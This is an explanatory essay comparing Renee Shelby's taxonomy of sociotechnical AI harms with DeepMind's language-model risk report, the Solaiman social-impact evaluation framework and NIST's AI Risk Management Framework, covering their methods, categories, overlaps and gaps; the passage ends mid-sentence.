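# Renee Shelby's taxonomy of AI harms compared with the DeepMind, Solaiman and NIST frameworks

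## The Shelby taxonomy and how it was made

A taxonomy of AI harms is a list, grouped by type, of the ways AI systems can hurt people, communities and societies. Teams that build or review a system use it before launch to identify what could go wrong and for whom. Researchers use it to decide what to measure and to give the same problem the same name across papers.

Four widely used documents of this general kind appeared between December 2021 and August 2023:

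- **The Shelby taxonomy.** Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, sorted the harms that computing researchers had described up to 2022. They presented the final version that August at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.
- **The DeepMind report.** *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) sets out 21 risks in six areas.
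- **The Solaiman framework.** *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023) is a guide to evaluating what generative systems do to people and society.
- **The AI RMF.** The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), from January 2023, is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI.

Shelby and colleagues define *harm* as an adverse lived experience that results from a system's deployment and operation in the world. A model flaw that nobody has yet encountered is not a harm in this sense, but it may be a *risk*, which is a harm that may happen. In the AI RMF, the size of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. *Sociotechnical* means arising from a technical system together with the social setting and power relations in which people use it. For example, how a face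 classifier with two gender labels affects a non-binary person depends a good deal on who relies on the label and for what. The *unit of analysis* is what a framework sorts into categories, such as experiences, a model's risks or measurable properties. The four documents differ on this more than their similar category names suggest.

### Scattered research and clashing terms

Shelby and colleagues started from a practical complaint. Computing researchers had written a great deal about harm, but each paper tended to take up one notion of it, and a product team that wanted to check a system for everything had no single place to look. The taxonomies that did exist had narrower jobs:

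- Some covered one domain, such as social media, cyberbullying or cyberattacks. They are good on context but carry over badly to a recommender system or an object detector, which companies deploy in many settings.
- Some covered one type of model. DeepMind's work on language models belongs here, as does work on image captioning. They suit a team with a single model in front of it. They suit a search engine team less well, because several models run there at once and much of the harm depends on how people use the product.
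- Some sorted failures. Jack Bandy's review of algorithm audits, for instance, has four problem behaviors: discrimination, distortion, exploitation and misjudgment. A list like that helps an auditor find the fault, but it is often little help in working out who gets hurt.

Papers also used different names for the same harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on benchmarks for language models, calls unequal performance across social groups "capability fairness", while in the Shelby taxonomy it comes under quality-of-service harm. Metcalf, Moss and Singh worried instead, in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* (2023), that the vocabulary was too small, with surveillance, bias and opacity used to describe nearly every harm. Both problems can occur in the same field, because some harms may have several names while others have none.

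Two of the few terms that had settled date from 2017. That year Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach gave a conference paper that, according to *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024), divided harms into those of allocation and those of representation. Crawford then presented the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Gizmodo quoted her definition of an allocative harm, "when a system allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", with mortgage decisions as the example.

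Fairness research had mostly dealt with allocation, and Crawford wanted it to look at representation too. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, retell her example that a system representing Black people as inherently more criminal does harm whether or not anyone uses it to make a hiring decision. Image taggers and language systems seldom allocate jobs or loans, as *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out, but their outputs affect what people believe about a social group and so affect that group's standing.

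Quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some groups than for others, is harder to trace to a single talk or paper. The category is used in Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit that Microsoft described in a 2020 technical report. The toolkit's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, explains that Fairlearn concentrates on this harm and on allocation harm because they are the easiest to measure.

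### From 210 sources to five categories

Shelby and colleagues used a scoping review, which maps what a literature contains and covers a broader range of topics and study designs than a systematic review. The resulting taxonomy shows which harms researchers have described, but not how often those harms happen or how severe they are.

The collecting ran from February to July 2022:

1. The authors searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large database of computing research, for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", "AI harm", "data harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm". This gave 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates.
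2. They followed up citations, ran keyword searches on non-governmental and professional organizations, and drew on their own knowledge and networks. This added 125 sources.
3. They excluded 38 of the 210, either because the full text was unavailable or because the source did not discuss both an algorithmic technology and a harm or adverse impact from it.
4. That left a corpus of 172.

Conference papers made up 46% of the corpus, journal articles 32%, and gray literature (mostly preprints) 22%. About two thirds of the corpus dated from 2020 to 2022. The search closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the corpus doesn't include the research on generative systems that followed.

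Two researchers then read each source in full and independently recorded how it defined or framed harm. They gave each new concept a code, or short label, and continued until they found no new themes in further papers.

The team grouped its codes into categories using reflexive thematic analysis, a qualitative method developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Researchers read the material closely, group the codes into themes, and regroup them as their understanding changes. The method assumes that a researcher's standpoint influences their interpretation, so discussing disagreements is part of the analysis. Another team could reasonably derive somewhat different categories from the same 172 sources.

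Some codes were easy to merge, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". The authors put stalking and the sharing of explicit images without consent into a provisional cluster for hate, harassment and violence. When a cluster had a dominant term, judged by how often the literature cited it, they used that term as the heading. They did three rounds of clustering and rewording. They kept the number of main categories manageable for practitioners who know very little about harms.

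Alongside this, from April to September 2022, four of the authors walked groups of outsiders through the drafts: product and program managers, engineers working on fairness, product policy researchers, and a combined group of ethicists and social scientists. Their comments led the authors to distinguish more clearly between harm a system causes directly and harm people do with it, such as harassment. The authors found all these people through their own networks, and nine of the eleven authors had a Google affiliation, so the feedback is probably better evidence of the taxonomy's usefulness inside a large technology company than elsewhere.

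### The categories and their sub-types

The finished taxonomy has five categories and 20 sub-types. The right-hand column gives the number of initial codes behind each category.

| Category | Sub-types | Initial codes |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping social groups; demeaning them; erasing them; alienating them; denying people the opportunity to self-identify; reifying essentialist social categories | 14 |
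| Allocative | Opportunity loss; economic loss | 11 |
| Quality-of-service | Alienation; increased labor; service or benefit loss | 10 |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or social control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | 66 |
| Social system or societal | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; macro socio-economic harms; environmental harms | 68 |

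**Representational harms** occur when a system portrays or classifies social groups in ways that reinforce unjust hierarchies. In one study of online search, the word "arrest" appeared in a larger share of the ads shown for Black-identifying first names than for white-identifying ones, which Shelby and her coauthors class as demeaning. A system erases a group when the group is systematically absent from its output, as when a woman planning her marriage searches for "lesbian wedding" and gets pictures of straight weddings. It alienates a group when its output fails to acknowledge someone's membership of that group, or an injustice the group has suffered. It denies self-identification when it classifies people without their knowledge or consent. It reifies a category when it treats something socially constructed as natural, for instance by inferring gender from the shape of a face.

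**Allocative harms** occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or money from some groups, typically ones that already have less. Opportunity loss covers areas like housing, education and healthcare. Economic loss covers discrimination in hiring, credit and insurance, price discrimination, and cases where online creators lose advertising income because of a sensitive characteristic. A clear example of allocative harm is a mortgage applicant being turned down because of a biased model.

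**Quality-of-service harms** include speech recognition performing worse for Black American speakers. Speakers who repeat a command or change their accent to be understood are doing extra labor, and if they give up, they lose the service. Shelby et al. call the frustration along the way alienation, meaning how a person feels when technology fails them because of who they are. A little confusingly, they use nearly the same word under representational harms for what a system outputs about a group.

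**Interpersonal harms** arise when the actions that a technology's design makes possible (its affordances) damage relations between people or communities. One woman in the corpus had left a controlling partner, who then began turning up wherever she was. When the air conditioning in her car went off and would not restart, a call to customer support revealed that a second person was using the car's app. The category also covers damage to someone's sense of self and agency with no other person involved, and inferences from data, such as shopping analytics that detected a woman's pregnancy before her father knew of it.

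**Social system or societal harms** are large-scale effects that people often feel only indirectly and that need not come from any single incident. Political and civic harms include bots that fake mass agreement and sway votes. Information harms include *malinformation*, which is true information shared to hurt someone. Macro socio-economic harms include the exploitation of workers and "flash crashes" in automated markets, and environmental harms include the energy and water that training and running models consume.

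### Where the vocabulary was settled

Interpersonal and societal harms account for 134 of the 169 initial codes. Shelby's team says that the allocative, representational and quality-of-service categories reflect strong agreement on definitions in the literature, while the interpersonal and societal categories took shape as the team sorted the codes. The code counts are consistent with this, since the team reduced 14 representational codes to six sub-types, a little over two codes each, but 66 interpersonal codes to only four, more than sixteen each. The interpersonal and societal categories therefore depend much more on the team's judgment than the other three, which mostly record terms that other researchers already shared.

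There are two reasons to be careful with this. "Allocative harm" and "representational harm" were search phrases, so the search was bound to find papers that used those terms in the established way. A low count can also mean that little has been written on the subject. In the February 2023 preprint of the taxonomy, Shelby and her coauthors name quality-of-service harm, which has ten codes, as an area where researchers had probably not yet described the full range of harms.

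Later evidence supports that second reading. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) applied the taxonomy to 76 publications on disability and marked 175 instances of harm. Quality-of-service harms were especially common. They also found three patterns missing from the taxonomy and classed two of them as quality-of-service harms. In one, users with sensory disabilities may have no way to check a model's output. In the other, institutions may rush in assistive technology to meet accommodation duties cheaply, weakening existing support.

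### Levels of impact and overlapping categories

Shelby and colleagues describe the effects of algorithmic systems at micro, meso and macro levels, which Wang and colleagues describe as individual, community and societal. The levels do not correspond one to one with the five categories. A participant in one study of image search, commenting on results for "thug" that showed mostly Black men, said that this damages Black men, then Black families, and so the whole Black community. Shelby and colleagues put this example under cultural harms, at the societal end, but put the "arrest" ads, which feed a similar prejudice, under representational harms. The choice of heading depends on whether one considers the output itself or the harm that builds up over time.

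A simpler reason one incident can fall under several headings is that it can cause several harms. A borrower in a study of instant-loan apps in India said that the app had messaged friends and family to say the loan was unpaid. The borrower lost friends, then a job, and attempted suicide. Shelby and colleagues use this account to illustrate diminished health and well-being, but it also describes a privacy violation and an economic loss. They warn that the categories have gray areas and ask users of the taxonomy to consider the dimensions of a harm together.

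Anyone counting harms has to decide how to handle scenarios that fit more than one category. Wang and colleagues first gave each scenario every label that fit. For example, a chatbot that described disability in stereotyped terms and left out non-physical disabilities got both "stereotyping" and "erasing". On a second pass, they either picked one root harm or split the scenario into separate instances. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sorts published ethics measures by the Shelby categories, reports 104 for representational harm and 198 for allocative harm. But gaps between groups in outcomes, errors and performance appear under allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm, often with similar measures. The sorting followed each source paper's framing, so these totals partly reflect how researchers describe their work.

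### Limits, and the case for publishing anyway

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus is mainly English-language scholarship with a largely Western outlook, and they expect this to affect which experiences count as harm. They also note that community groups that campaign on the design and use of algorithms hardly appear, because the search concentrated on academic outlets. People who live with a harm may also describe it quite differently from the researchers who write about it.

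They also worry that, like any list, the taxonomy can hinder practitioners' imagination and draw attention away from harms that are not on it. A team that works through 20 sub-types may stop looking once it reaches the end. They warn against treating the list as final and comprehensive, or using it alone to quantify the overall degree of harm a system may pose. That warning seems right, because the categories overlap and the method does not weigh one harm against another. They add that harm is not the only thing worth assessing. Someone who struggles to exercise a right to move or delete their data has a real grievance that the word "harm" may not capture.

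Shelby and her co-authors published the taxonomy because they thought working without a shared list of harms would be worse. Without one, a review depends on the mental models of whoever happens to take part in the decision. A common vocabulary lets managers, engineers and social scientists in different organizations discuss the same harms, and a team can add the taxonomy to its existing assessment process. Shelby and her co-authors deliberately gave no rules for identifying, evaluating or controlling harms, because they thought being too prescriptive would make the taxonomy harder to fit into different people's work.

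## The three other frameworks in their own terms

Shelby and colleagues collected harms that other researchers had already described. DeepMind's researchers began in autumn 2020, more than a year before the Shelby team's search, and were partly trying to list harms nobody had seen yet. Large language models were new then, and only a few groups had enough access to test them.

### The DeepMind report: 21 risks of language models

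Twenty-three DeepMind researchers finished writing *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in summer 2021. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) describe the method in the conference version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*. Researchers from different disciplines first held "horizon-scanning" workshops to discuss which problems had already appeared and which might come next. They then checked for gaps against work in computer science, philosophy, gender studies and political science, as well as policy papers and news articles.

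The DeepMind taxonomy sorts risks by area and marks each one "observed" or "anticipated". A risk is observed if there was already evidence of it in language models, and anticipated if it had not yet appeared but the researchers thought it likely enough to deserve attention.

| Risk area | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; norms that exclude people; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | None |
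| Information hazards | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; revealing other sensitive information, such as security flaws |
| Misinformation harms | False or misleading information; material harm from bad information, as in medicine or law; leading users into unethical or illegal acts | None |
| Malicious uses | None | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and targeted manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
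| Human-computer interaction harms | Reinforcing stereotypes by giving an assistant a gender or ethnicity | Unsafe reliance on systems that seem human; exploiting users' trust |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Environmental costs of operation; unequal access to the benefits | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies |

That makes 11 observed risks and 10 anticipated ones. The labels date quickly, as the team expected. For example, all four malicious uses were still labelled "anticipated" in 2021, but three years later Solaiman and colleagues' *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* cited research showing that Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese state-linked groups were using language models for reconnaissance, social engineering and cyber operations.

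The DeepMind team also explained how the harms in each area arise. Misinformation, for example, occurs because a model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. Training only on true sentences would not solve this, because a model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", which may be false.

The framework separates risks for practical reasons. Smaller, separate risks are easier to work on, and a developer who knows about a risk early can act before anyone gets hurt. The framework is also meant to help developers consider all the risks together, because fixing one can make another worse. For instance, some methods for reducing toxic language make models work less well for marginalized groups.

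#### Tracing a risk to its origin

The report links risks to the points where they can arise, from the choice of training data to the accessibility of finished applications. The idea is that knowing where a risk starts suggests where to tackle it.

Leaked personal data is the clearest example. Someone's address gets into a model's training data, perhaps because another person posted it online. The model memorizes the address and later reproduces it for a stranger. ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers in this way. Researchers studying GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, estimated that at least 0.1% of its outputs contained text copied word for word from the training data, and some of that text identified people.

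A developer can intervene at several stages:

1. Before training, it can remove private data from the corpus. This tackles the risk at its origin, but may be impractical for huge quantities of text scraped from the web.
2. During training, it can use differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any one record can affect the model.
3. After training, it can restrict who uses the model and for what.

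A model may also correctly infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from how they write, even if the corpus contains none of their data. The person may feel much the same violation of privacy, but removing data from the corpus would not have prevented it. The developer would have to stop the model from making that kind of inference. This is a good argument for tracing origins. However, the DeepMind paper calls the origin only a partial guide, since a fix further downstream is sometimes easier.

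#### Exclusions and later versions

The DeepMind team left out four kinds of risk:

- Risks from training a model, such as poor working conditions for data annotators. The environmental cost of training gets only a brief mention.
- Risks that depend on a specific application, such as a therapy chatbot. General conversational agents are an exception.
- Risks from models that combine language with other modalities, such as vision or robotics.
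- Risks from capabilities several years away, or from superintelligence.

"Several years away" meant several years from 2021, so the last exclusion may cover things current models can do. The team did not weigh benefits either, so readers cannot decide from the report whether a particular model is worth building.

The 2022 conference version kept the 21 risks but renamed two areas "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion" and "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". It also put evidence and possible mitigations next to each observed risk, which makes it more useful to someone working on just one of them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from many published frameworks, used this version as the starting point for its own taxonomy, partly because it was among the most cited and its categories were common in other taxonomies.

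DeepMind then turned from listing risks to testing for them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed three layers of evaluation and extended the work to images, audio and video. For misinformation, the layers work like this:

- **Capability:** how likely the system is to produce factual errors.
- **Human interaction:** whether those errors mislead people, which depends on who uses the system and whether the application labels synthetic content.
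- **Systemic impact:** whether public trust in shared media suffers, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers.

DeepMind borrowed this approach from safety engineering, where checking each component separately can miss failures that come from how components and people interact. It considers capability tests essential but insufficient. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among human annotators, still presents the three layers in this form.

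### The Solaiman framework: what evaluators can measure

Four months before DeepMind proposed its layers, Solaiman and colleagues made a similar distinction between what evaluators can test in a system and what they have to study among people. They were responding to the lack of an official standard for evaluating the social impact of generative AI. Developers often relied on their own internal evaluations, and some tested multilingual systems only in English.

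Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the independent researcher Zeerak Talat led the work. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government took part in two workshops. In the first, they discussed the possible impacts of systems that generate different kinds of content, such as text or images. In the second, they examined which impacts evaluators could assess and how well existing methods did so. About a year of literature reviews followed, leading to the June 2024 version.

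Solaiman and colleagues define *social impact* as a system's effect on people and communities, with a focus on active harm that can be evaluated. They cover only risks that researchers have documented or that follow directly from current methods. They exclude existential risk and other effects on future generations.

Seven categories apply to a *base system*, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application:

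- **Bias, stereotypes and representational harms**, such as the traits a model associates with a religious group.
- **Cultural values and sensitive content**, including hate speech. What counts as sensitive differs between cultures.
- **Disparate performance**, where a system works less well for some groups.
- **Environmental costs**, mainly energy use and carbon emissions.
- **Privacy and data protection**, including the memorized training data discussed above.
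- **Financial costs**, which limit who can afford to build or use a system.
- **Data and content moderation labor**, which covers the pay, conditions and recognition of the people who label data and review outputs.

The other five categories concern people and society, and depend much more on how someone deploys the system:

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and autonomy | Overreliance on outputs; trust in media and information; privacy and sense of self |
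| Inequality, marginalization and violence | Abusive or violent content; erasure of communities; long-term marginalization |
| Concentration of authority | Imposed norms and values; military use, surveillance and weaponization |
| Labor and creativity | Effects on the economy and jobs; ownership of creative work |
| Ecosystem and environment | Environmental impacts; widening gaps in resources |

Privacy appears on both sides. An evaluator can prompt a base system and check whether it reproduces a phone number from its training data. It is much harder to measure any later harm to the person whose number it was, such as a lost opportunity or a damaged reputation.

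#### Disparate performance as an example

To evaluate disparate performance, Solaiman and colleagues recommend applying the same criteria to each group and reporting the results separately. An average can hide a large gap. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's test questions are in English and 10% are in Swahili. If it answers 95% of the English questions correctly but only half of the Swahili ones, it still scores over 90% overall.

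Evaluators can also look at the worst result for any group, compare how often the system makes things up in each language, and test dialects within a language. For an image generator, they might compare the quality and realism of pictures of different subjects.

These tests still miss a good deal:

- Languages with little digital text tend to have fewer benchmarks too, so evaluations may be scarcest where performance is worst.
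- People belong to several groups at once. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, far too many to test properly.
- Small groups provide little data, which makes their results uncertain.
- The chosen measure of performance may not reflect what the people affected need.

Disparate performance comes up again in the part of the framework about society. A developer may add a filter for offensive language that also removes words a community has reclaimed. Solaiman et al. suggest repeating the disparate-performance tests after such a change, since the results can indicate whether the system is erasing that community. The longer-term effect would still depend on where and how people use the system.

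#### What changed, and what the authors concede

The 2024 version has the same seven and five categories as the first and differs mainly in detail. It credits the contributors to individual categories, and it often lists methods separately for text, images, audio and video, which the first version had mostly discussed together. The separate lists make it more useful to someone who already knows what kind of system they have to test.

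Solaiman et al. do not think anyone can fully measure social impact. Testing a base system gives only a narrow view because so much depends on its eventual use, but they consider it necessary because a base model may end up in many different products. They also separate evaluation, which improves understanding of an impact, from mitigation, which someone else then has to carry out. They do suggest interventions for the society categories, though, such as labeling AI-generated content or giving people more control over the use of their data.

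### The AI RMF: a process for organizations

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risk. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts before publishing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations of any size, in any sector.

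Because risk in the AI RMF depends on both severity and likelihood, a grave but improbable failure and a minor but frequent one can both need attention. There is no set formula for combining the two. Three kinds of things can suffer harm:

- people, whether as individuals, communities or a whole society;
- organizations;
- ecosystems, including the natural environment.

A faulty hiring tool, for example, could harm both the applicants it rejects and the company that bought it.

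The NIST framework lists seven traits of a trustworthy system. One is that the system is valid and reliable, which is the base for the rest, since a system that doesn't do its job can hardly be trustworthy. Another, that it is accountable and transparent, relates to all the others. The remaining five are safety; security and resilience; privacy enhancement; explainability and interpretability; and fairness, with harmful bias managed.

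The NIST framework has four functions. *Govern* covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture, and informs the other three functions, which apply to particular systems. A company considering the hiring tool would *map* its context and risks, including risks to applicants who never use the tool. It would *measure* those risks, perhaps by comparing error rates between groups, and then *manage* them by deciding which to deal with first and whether to fix, restrict or drop the tool.

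NIST argues that organizations cannot eliminate every risk and waste resources if they try. In its view, a common process helps them focus on the greatest risks, and because the process is general, they can also apply it to new ones.

#### Risk tolerance and the limits of measurement

NIST does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. It says organizations should follow the laws and sector rules that apply to them and, where there are none, define a reasonable tolerance themselves. Two companies could therefore follow the framework carefully, get the same test results and make opposite decisions.

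In *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of its chapter on risk, NIST advises organizations to stop development and deployment safely if a risk is unacceptable, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. They can resume once they can manage the risk sufficiently. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "unacceptable", so the decision relies heavily on the organization's judgment.

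NIST acknowledges that measurement is another weak point. Experts do not agree on reliable metrics. People can game a metric or oversimplify it, and laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. A developer and a company that deploys its model may see different risks. NIST cautions that failing to measure a risk does not show that it is high or low.

Adopting the NIST framework does not change an organization without commitment from senior management. Smaller organizations may face different difficulties from large ones. NIST is now revising the framework.

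#### The 12 risks of generative AI

The original AI RMF has no detailed list of risks for any one technology. NIST supplied one for generative AI in July 2024, under an executive order from President Biden, with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). A *profile* applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. This one covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

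1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** false content that a system presents confidently, often called hallucination.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** this includes encouragement of self-harm or crime.
4. **Data privacy:** leaks or unauthorized use of personal data, and the re-identification of anonymous people.
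5. **Environmental impacts:** damage from the computing that models require.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization:** amplified prejudice, unequal performance, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people relying too heavily on a system, becoming emotionally entangled with it, or being unduly averse to it.
8. **Information integrity:** content that blurs fact and fiction or helps disinformation campaigns.
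9. **Information security:** easier cyberattacks, and new openings for attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. **Intellectual property:** unauthorized copying of protected work, or exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** chiefly synthetic sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** data or components from other companies that users cannot properly trace or vet.

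NIST says it included only risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. The first item fits that rule loosely, because NIST cited studies in which language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and it discussed the danger largely as a future one. Those studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

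The profile also suggests actions for each risk, though these mainly address four topics that a public working group had taken up: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure. It is likely to be less useful to a company with a different concern, such as its models' energy use.

According to a footnote in the profile, calling something a harm implies that it makes things worse than some baseline, and people may disagree about the right baseline when a system works better for one group than another. NIST therefore chose examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. A voice assistant that often misunderstands certain speakers but still saves them a little time would be a less clear case of harm by that standard, though the Shelby taxonomy would count it as a quality-of-service harm.

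## Where the categories overlap and where they leave gaps

The table below shows how the four frameworks treat 11 kinds of harm or cost. "Own" means the framework has a heading for the subject, at any level. "Folded" means the framework covers it only under a broader heading or splits it among several. "Absent" means it has no place in the framework's categories. AI RMF entries marked "profile" come from NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI.

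| | Shelby taxonomy | DeepMind report | Solaiman framework | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping and bias | Own: representational harms | Own: stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Own: bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Own: fairness, with harmful bias managed |
| Unequal performance | Own: quality-of-service harms | Own: worse performance for some languages and groups | Own: disparate performance | Folded into harmful bias (profile) |
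| Lost opportunities and income | Own: allocative harms | Folded into discrimination, job quality and creative economies | Folded into several society categories | Folded into harm to people |
| Privacy | Own: privacy violations | Own: leaking and inferring private information | Own: privacy and data protection | Own: privacy enhancement |
| False information | Own: information harms | Own: misinformation harms | Folded into trust in media and information | Own: confabulation; information integrity (profile) |
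| Abuse and malicious use | Folded: split among three sub-types | Own: malicious uses | Folded: split among three society categories | Folded: split among several risks (profile) |
| Manipulation, overreliance and loss of agency | Own: loss of agency | Own: human-computer interaction harms | Own: trustworthiness and autonomy | Own: human-AI configuration (profile) |
| Labor | Folded into macro socio-economic harms | Own: inequality and job quality (annotators excluded) | Own: data and content moderation labor; economy and labor market | Folded into harm to people |
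| Environment | Own: environmental harms | Own: environmental costs of operation | Own: environmental costs; environmental impacts | Own: harm to ecosystems |
| Harm to the deploying organization | Absent | Absent | Folded into privacy | Own: harm to organizations |
| Cost of building systems | Absent | Absent | Own: financial costs | Absent |

All five absences are in the last two rows. Bias, privacy, the environment and the manipulation row have a heading in every framework.

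The "Own" mark overstates the coverage, though. Shelby's team has a heading for loss of agency, which includes profiling that people cannot contest, but none for overreliance, possibly because their literature search closed before ChatGPT came out. Solaiman and colleagues do cover overreliance, and suggest asking a model about things that don't exist to see whether it refuses to answer. But none of their seven base-system categories is about factual accuracy. The closest is disparate performance, which includes comparing how often a model makes things up for different groups.

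Only the Shelby taxonomy has a heading for lost opportunities and income, which is surprising because "allocative harm" is one of the oldest terms in the field. The DeepMind and Solaiman frameworks probably lack one because a language model that has not been built into an application does not turn anyone down for a job. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the taxonomy, drew on research about systems that make or influence such decisions. Its examples include child-welfare screening tools that can amplify bias against poor parents, and job-matching systems that may steer Black candidates toward Black-owned businesses and white candidates toward white-owned ones.

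Solaiman's team mentions lost opportunities only in passing, as a possible result of a privacy violation or a community's erasure. A landlord who wanted to screen tenants with a language model would probably find the main danger fastest in the Shelby taxonomy.

### Data workers

The Solaiman framework has a separate category for people who label training data and review outputs. Solaiman and colleagues recommend checking these workers' conditions against published standards such as the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork Principles. They also want developers to record who the workers were, what instructions they received and how much they earned.

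Some of these workers spend long periods looking at child sexual abuse material or graphic violence. An evaluator can check whether their employer offers regular breaks and psychological support and limits how much traumatic material a worker sees in one session. These conditions are hard to check because developers often outsource the work, and people in precarious jobs may not be able to report bad conditions.

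Shelby and colleagues cover the same workers in one sentence on labor exploitation, under macro socio-economic harms. DeepMind's researchers deliberately left them out of *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, along with most other risks from training. Their list does include lower job quality, but that risk concerns people whose work a model changes or replaces.

Toxic language is one of DeepMind's 21 risks, and developers often reduce it by paying people to read and filter toxic text. Because the list leaves out harm to these workers, a company could improve its results on the list while making their lives worse. The DeepMind team warned that fixing one risk can aggravate another, but readers are unlikely to notice such a trade-off when the list omits one side of it.

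### Malicious use

DeepMind groups disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance in one area, because in each case someone is using the model to do harm. Shelby and colleagues spread similar material over three sub-types:

- Technology-facilitated violence includes stalking, sextortion and sexual images made without consent.
- Information harms include disinformation.
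- Political and civic harms include election interference, censorship and weapons of war.

Fraud has no obvious place in the Shelby taxonomy. The victim of a personalized scam loses money, but economic loss in the taxonomy is a kind of allocative harm, where a system withholds resources from some groups. Code for cyberattacks fits partly under privacy violations, but only if the attack exposes personal data. A security team would do better to start with the DeepMind report.

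The Solaiman framework also splits malicious use across categories. It places abusive content under inequality, marginalization and violence, and disinformation campaigns under both trust in media and concentration of authority. Concentration of authority also covers surveillance, weapons and cyberattacks. The framework includes phishing and fraud with cloned voices there too, but they fit poorly because neither requires authority.

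In 2024 Solaiman and colleagues knew of only a few evaluations that tested whether language models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. NIST (2026) reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation now assesses models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and chairs a task force of federal agencies on the national security risks of AI.

### Harm to organizations and the cost of systems

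The AI RMF explicitly includes harm to organizations, such as disrupted operations, financial loss and a damaged reputation. Shelby's team defines harm as a lived experience, which a company cannot have. They quote a definition of "data harms" that mentions setbacks to an "entity", but none of their 20 sub-types covers harm to organizations.

Solaiman and colleagues come a little closer in their privacy category. Companies often put proprietary information into a system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before the user's message, and the model may reveal it.

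Counting a company's own losses gives managers a reason to act even if they care little about ethics, but it can also distort priorities. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects good applicants, they are harmed whether or not anyone finds out, but the company's reputation is harmed only if someone does. A company that weights its reputation heavily might put more effort into avoiding publicity than into fixing the tool. NIST does not recommend this, but it lets each organization decide how to weight the harms.

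Only the Solaiman framework treats the cost of building and running a system as a social impact, because high costs shut people out. The DeepMind report lists unequal access to the benefits of language models, but has no heading for the cost of building the models. Total costs are hard to calculate because the usual estimates focus on computing and leave out much of the human labor.

This category can also reveal an inequality that would be easy to miss using the other frameworks. Companies often charge for access to a model by the token, which is a short piece of text, and text in a language that was rare in the model's training data can take more tokens. If a question takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, asking it in that language costs three times as much. Tests of answer quality would not detect this, because the answers might be equally good.

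### Shared sources behind the agreement

All four frameworks list privacy, but the teams did not work independently, as the considerable overlap in their reference lists shows. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that privacy belongs in a list of AI harms than it would be if each team had worked alone.

Shelby and colleagues quote the 2022 version of the DeepMind report as their main example of two sub-types, stereotyping and economic loss. They also cite it on emotional distress, privacy, information harms, creative work and the environment. The report therefore supports parts of all five of their categories except quality-of-service harm.

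Shelby's team puts some of DeepMind's material under different headings. As an example of economic loss, a type of allocative harm, they quote a passage about language models that harm artists by using their ideas without quite breaking copyright law. DeepMind's taxonomy classes this as damage to creative economies, in the area that covers automation. Shelby's team also cites the DeepMind paper for the claim that text-to-image models may undermine creative economies, although that paper is about language models.

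*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* cites both the Shelby taxonomy and the DeepMind report, once each, as examples of existing taxonomies. That is a fairly light debt, since its categories came out of workshops. But some of the same people worked on, or supplied material for, more than one framework:

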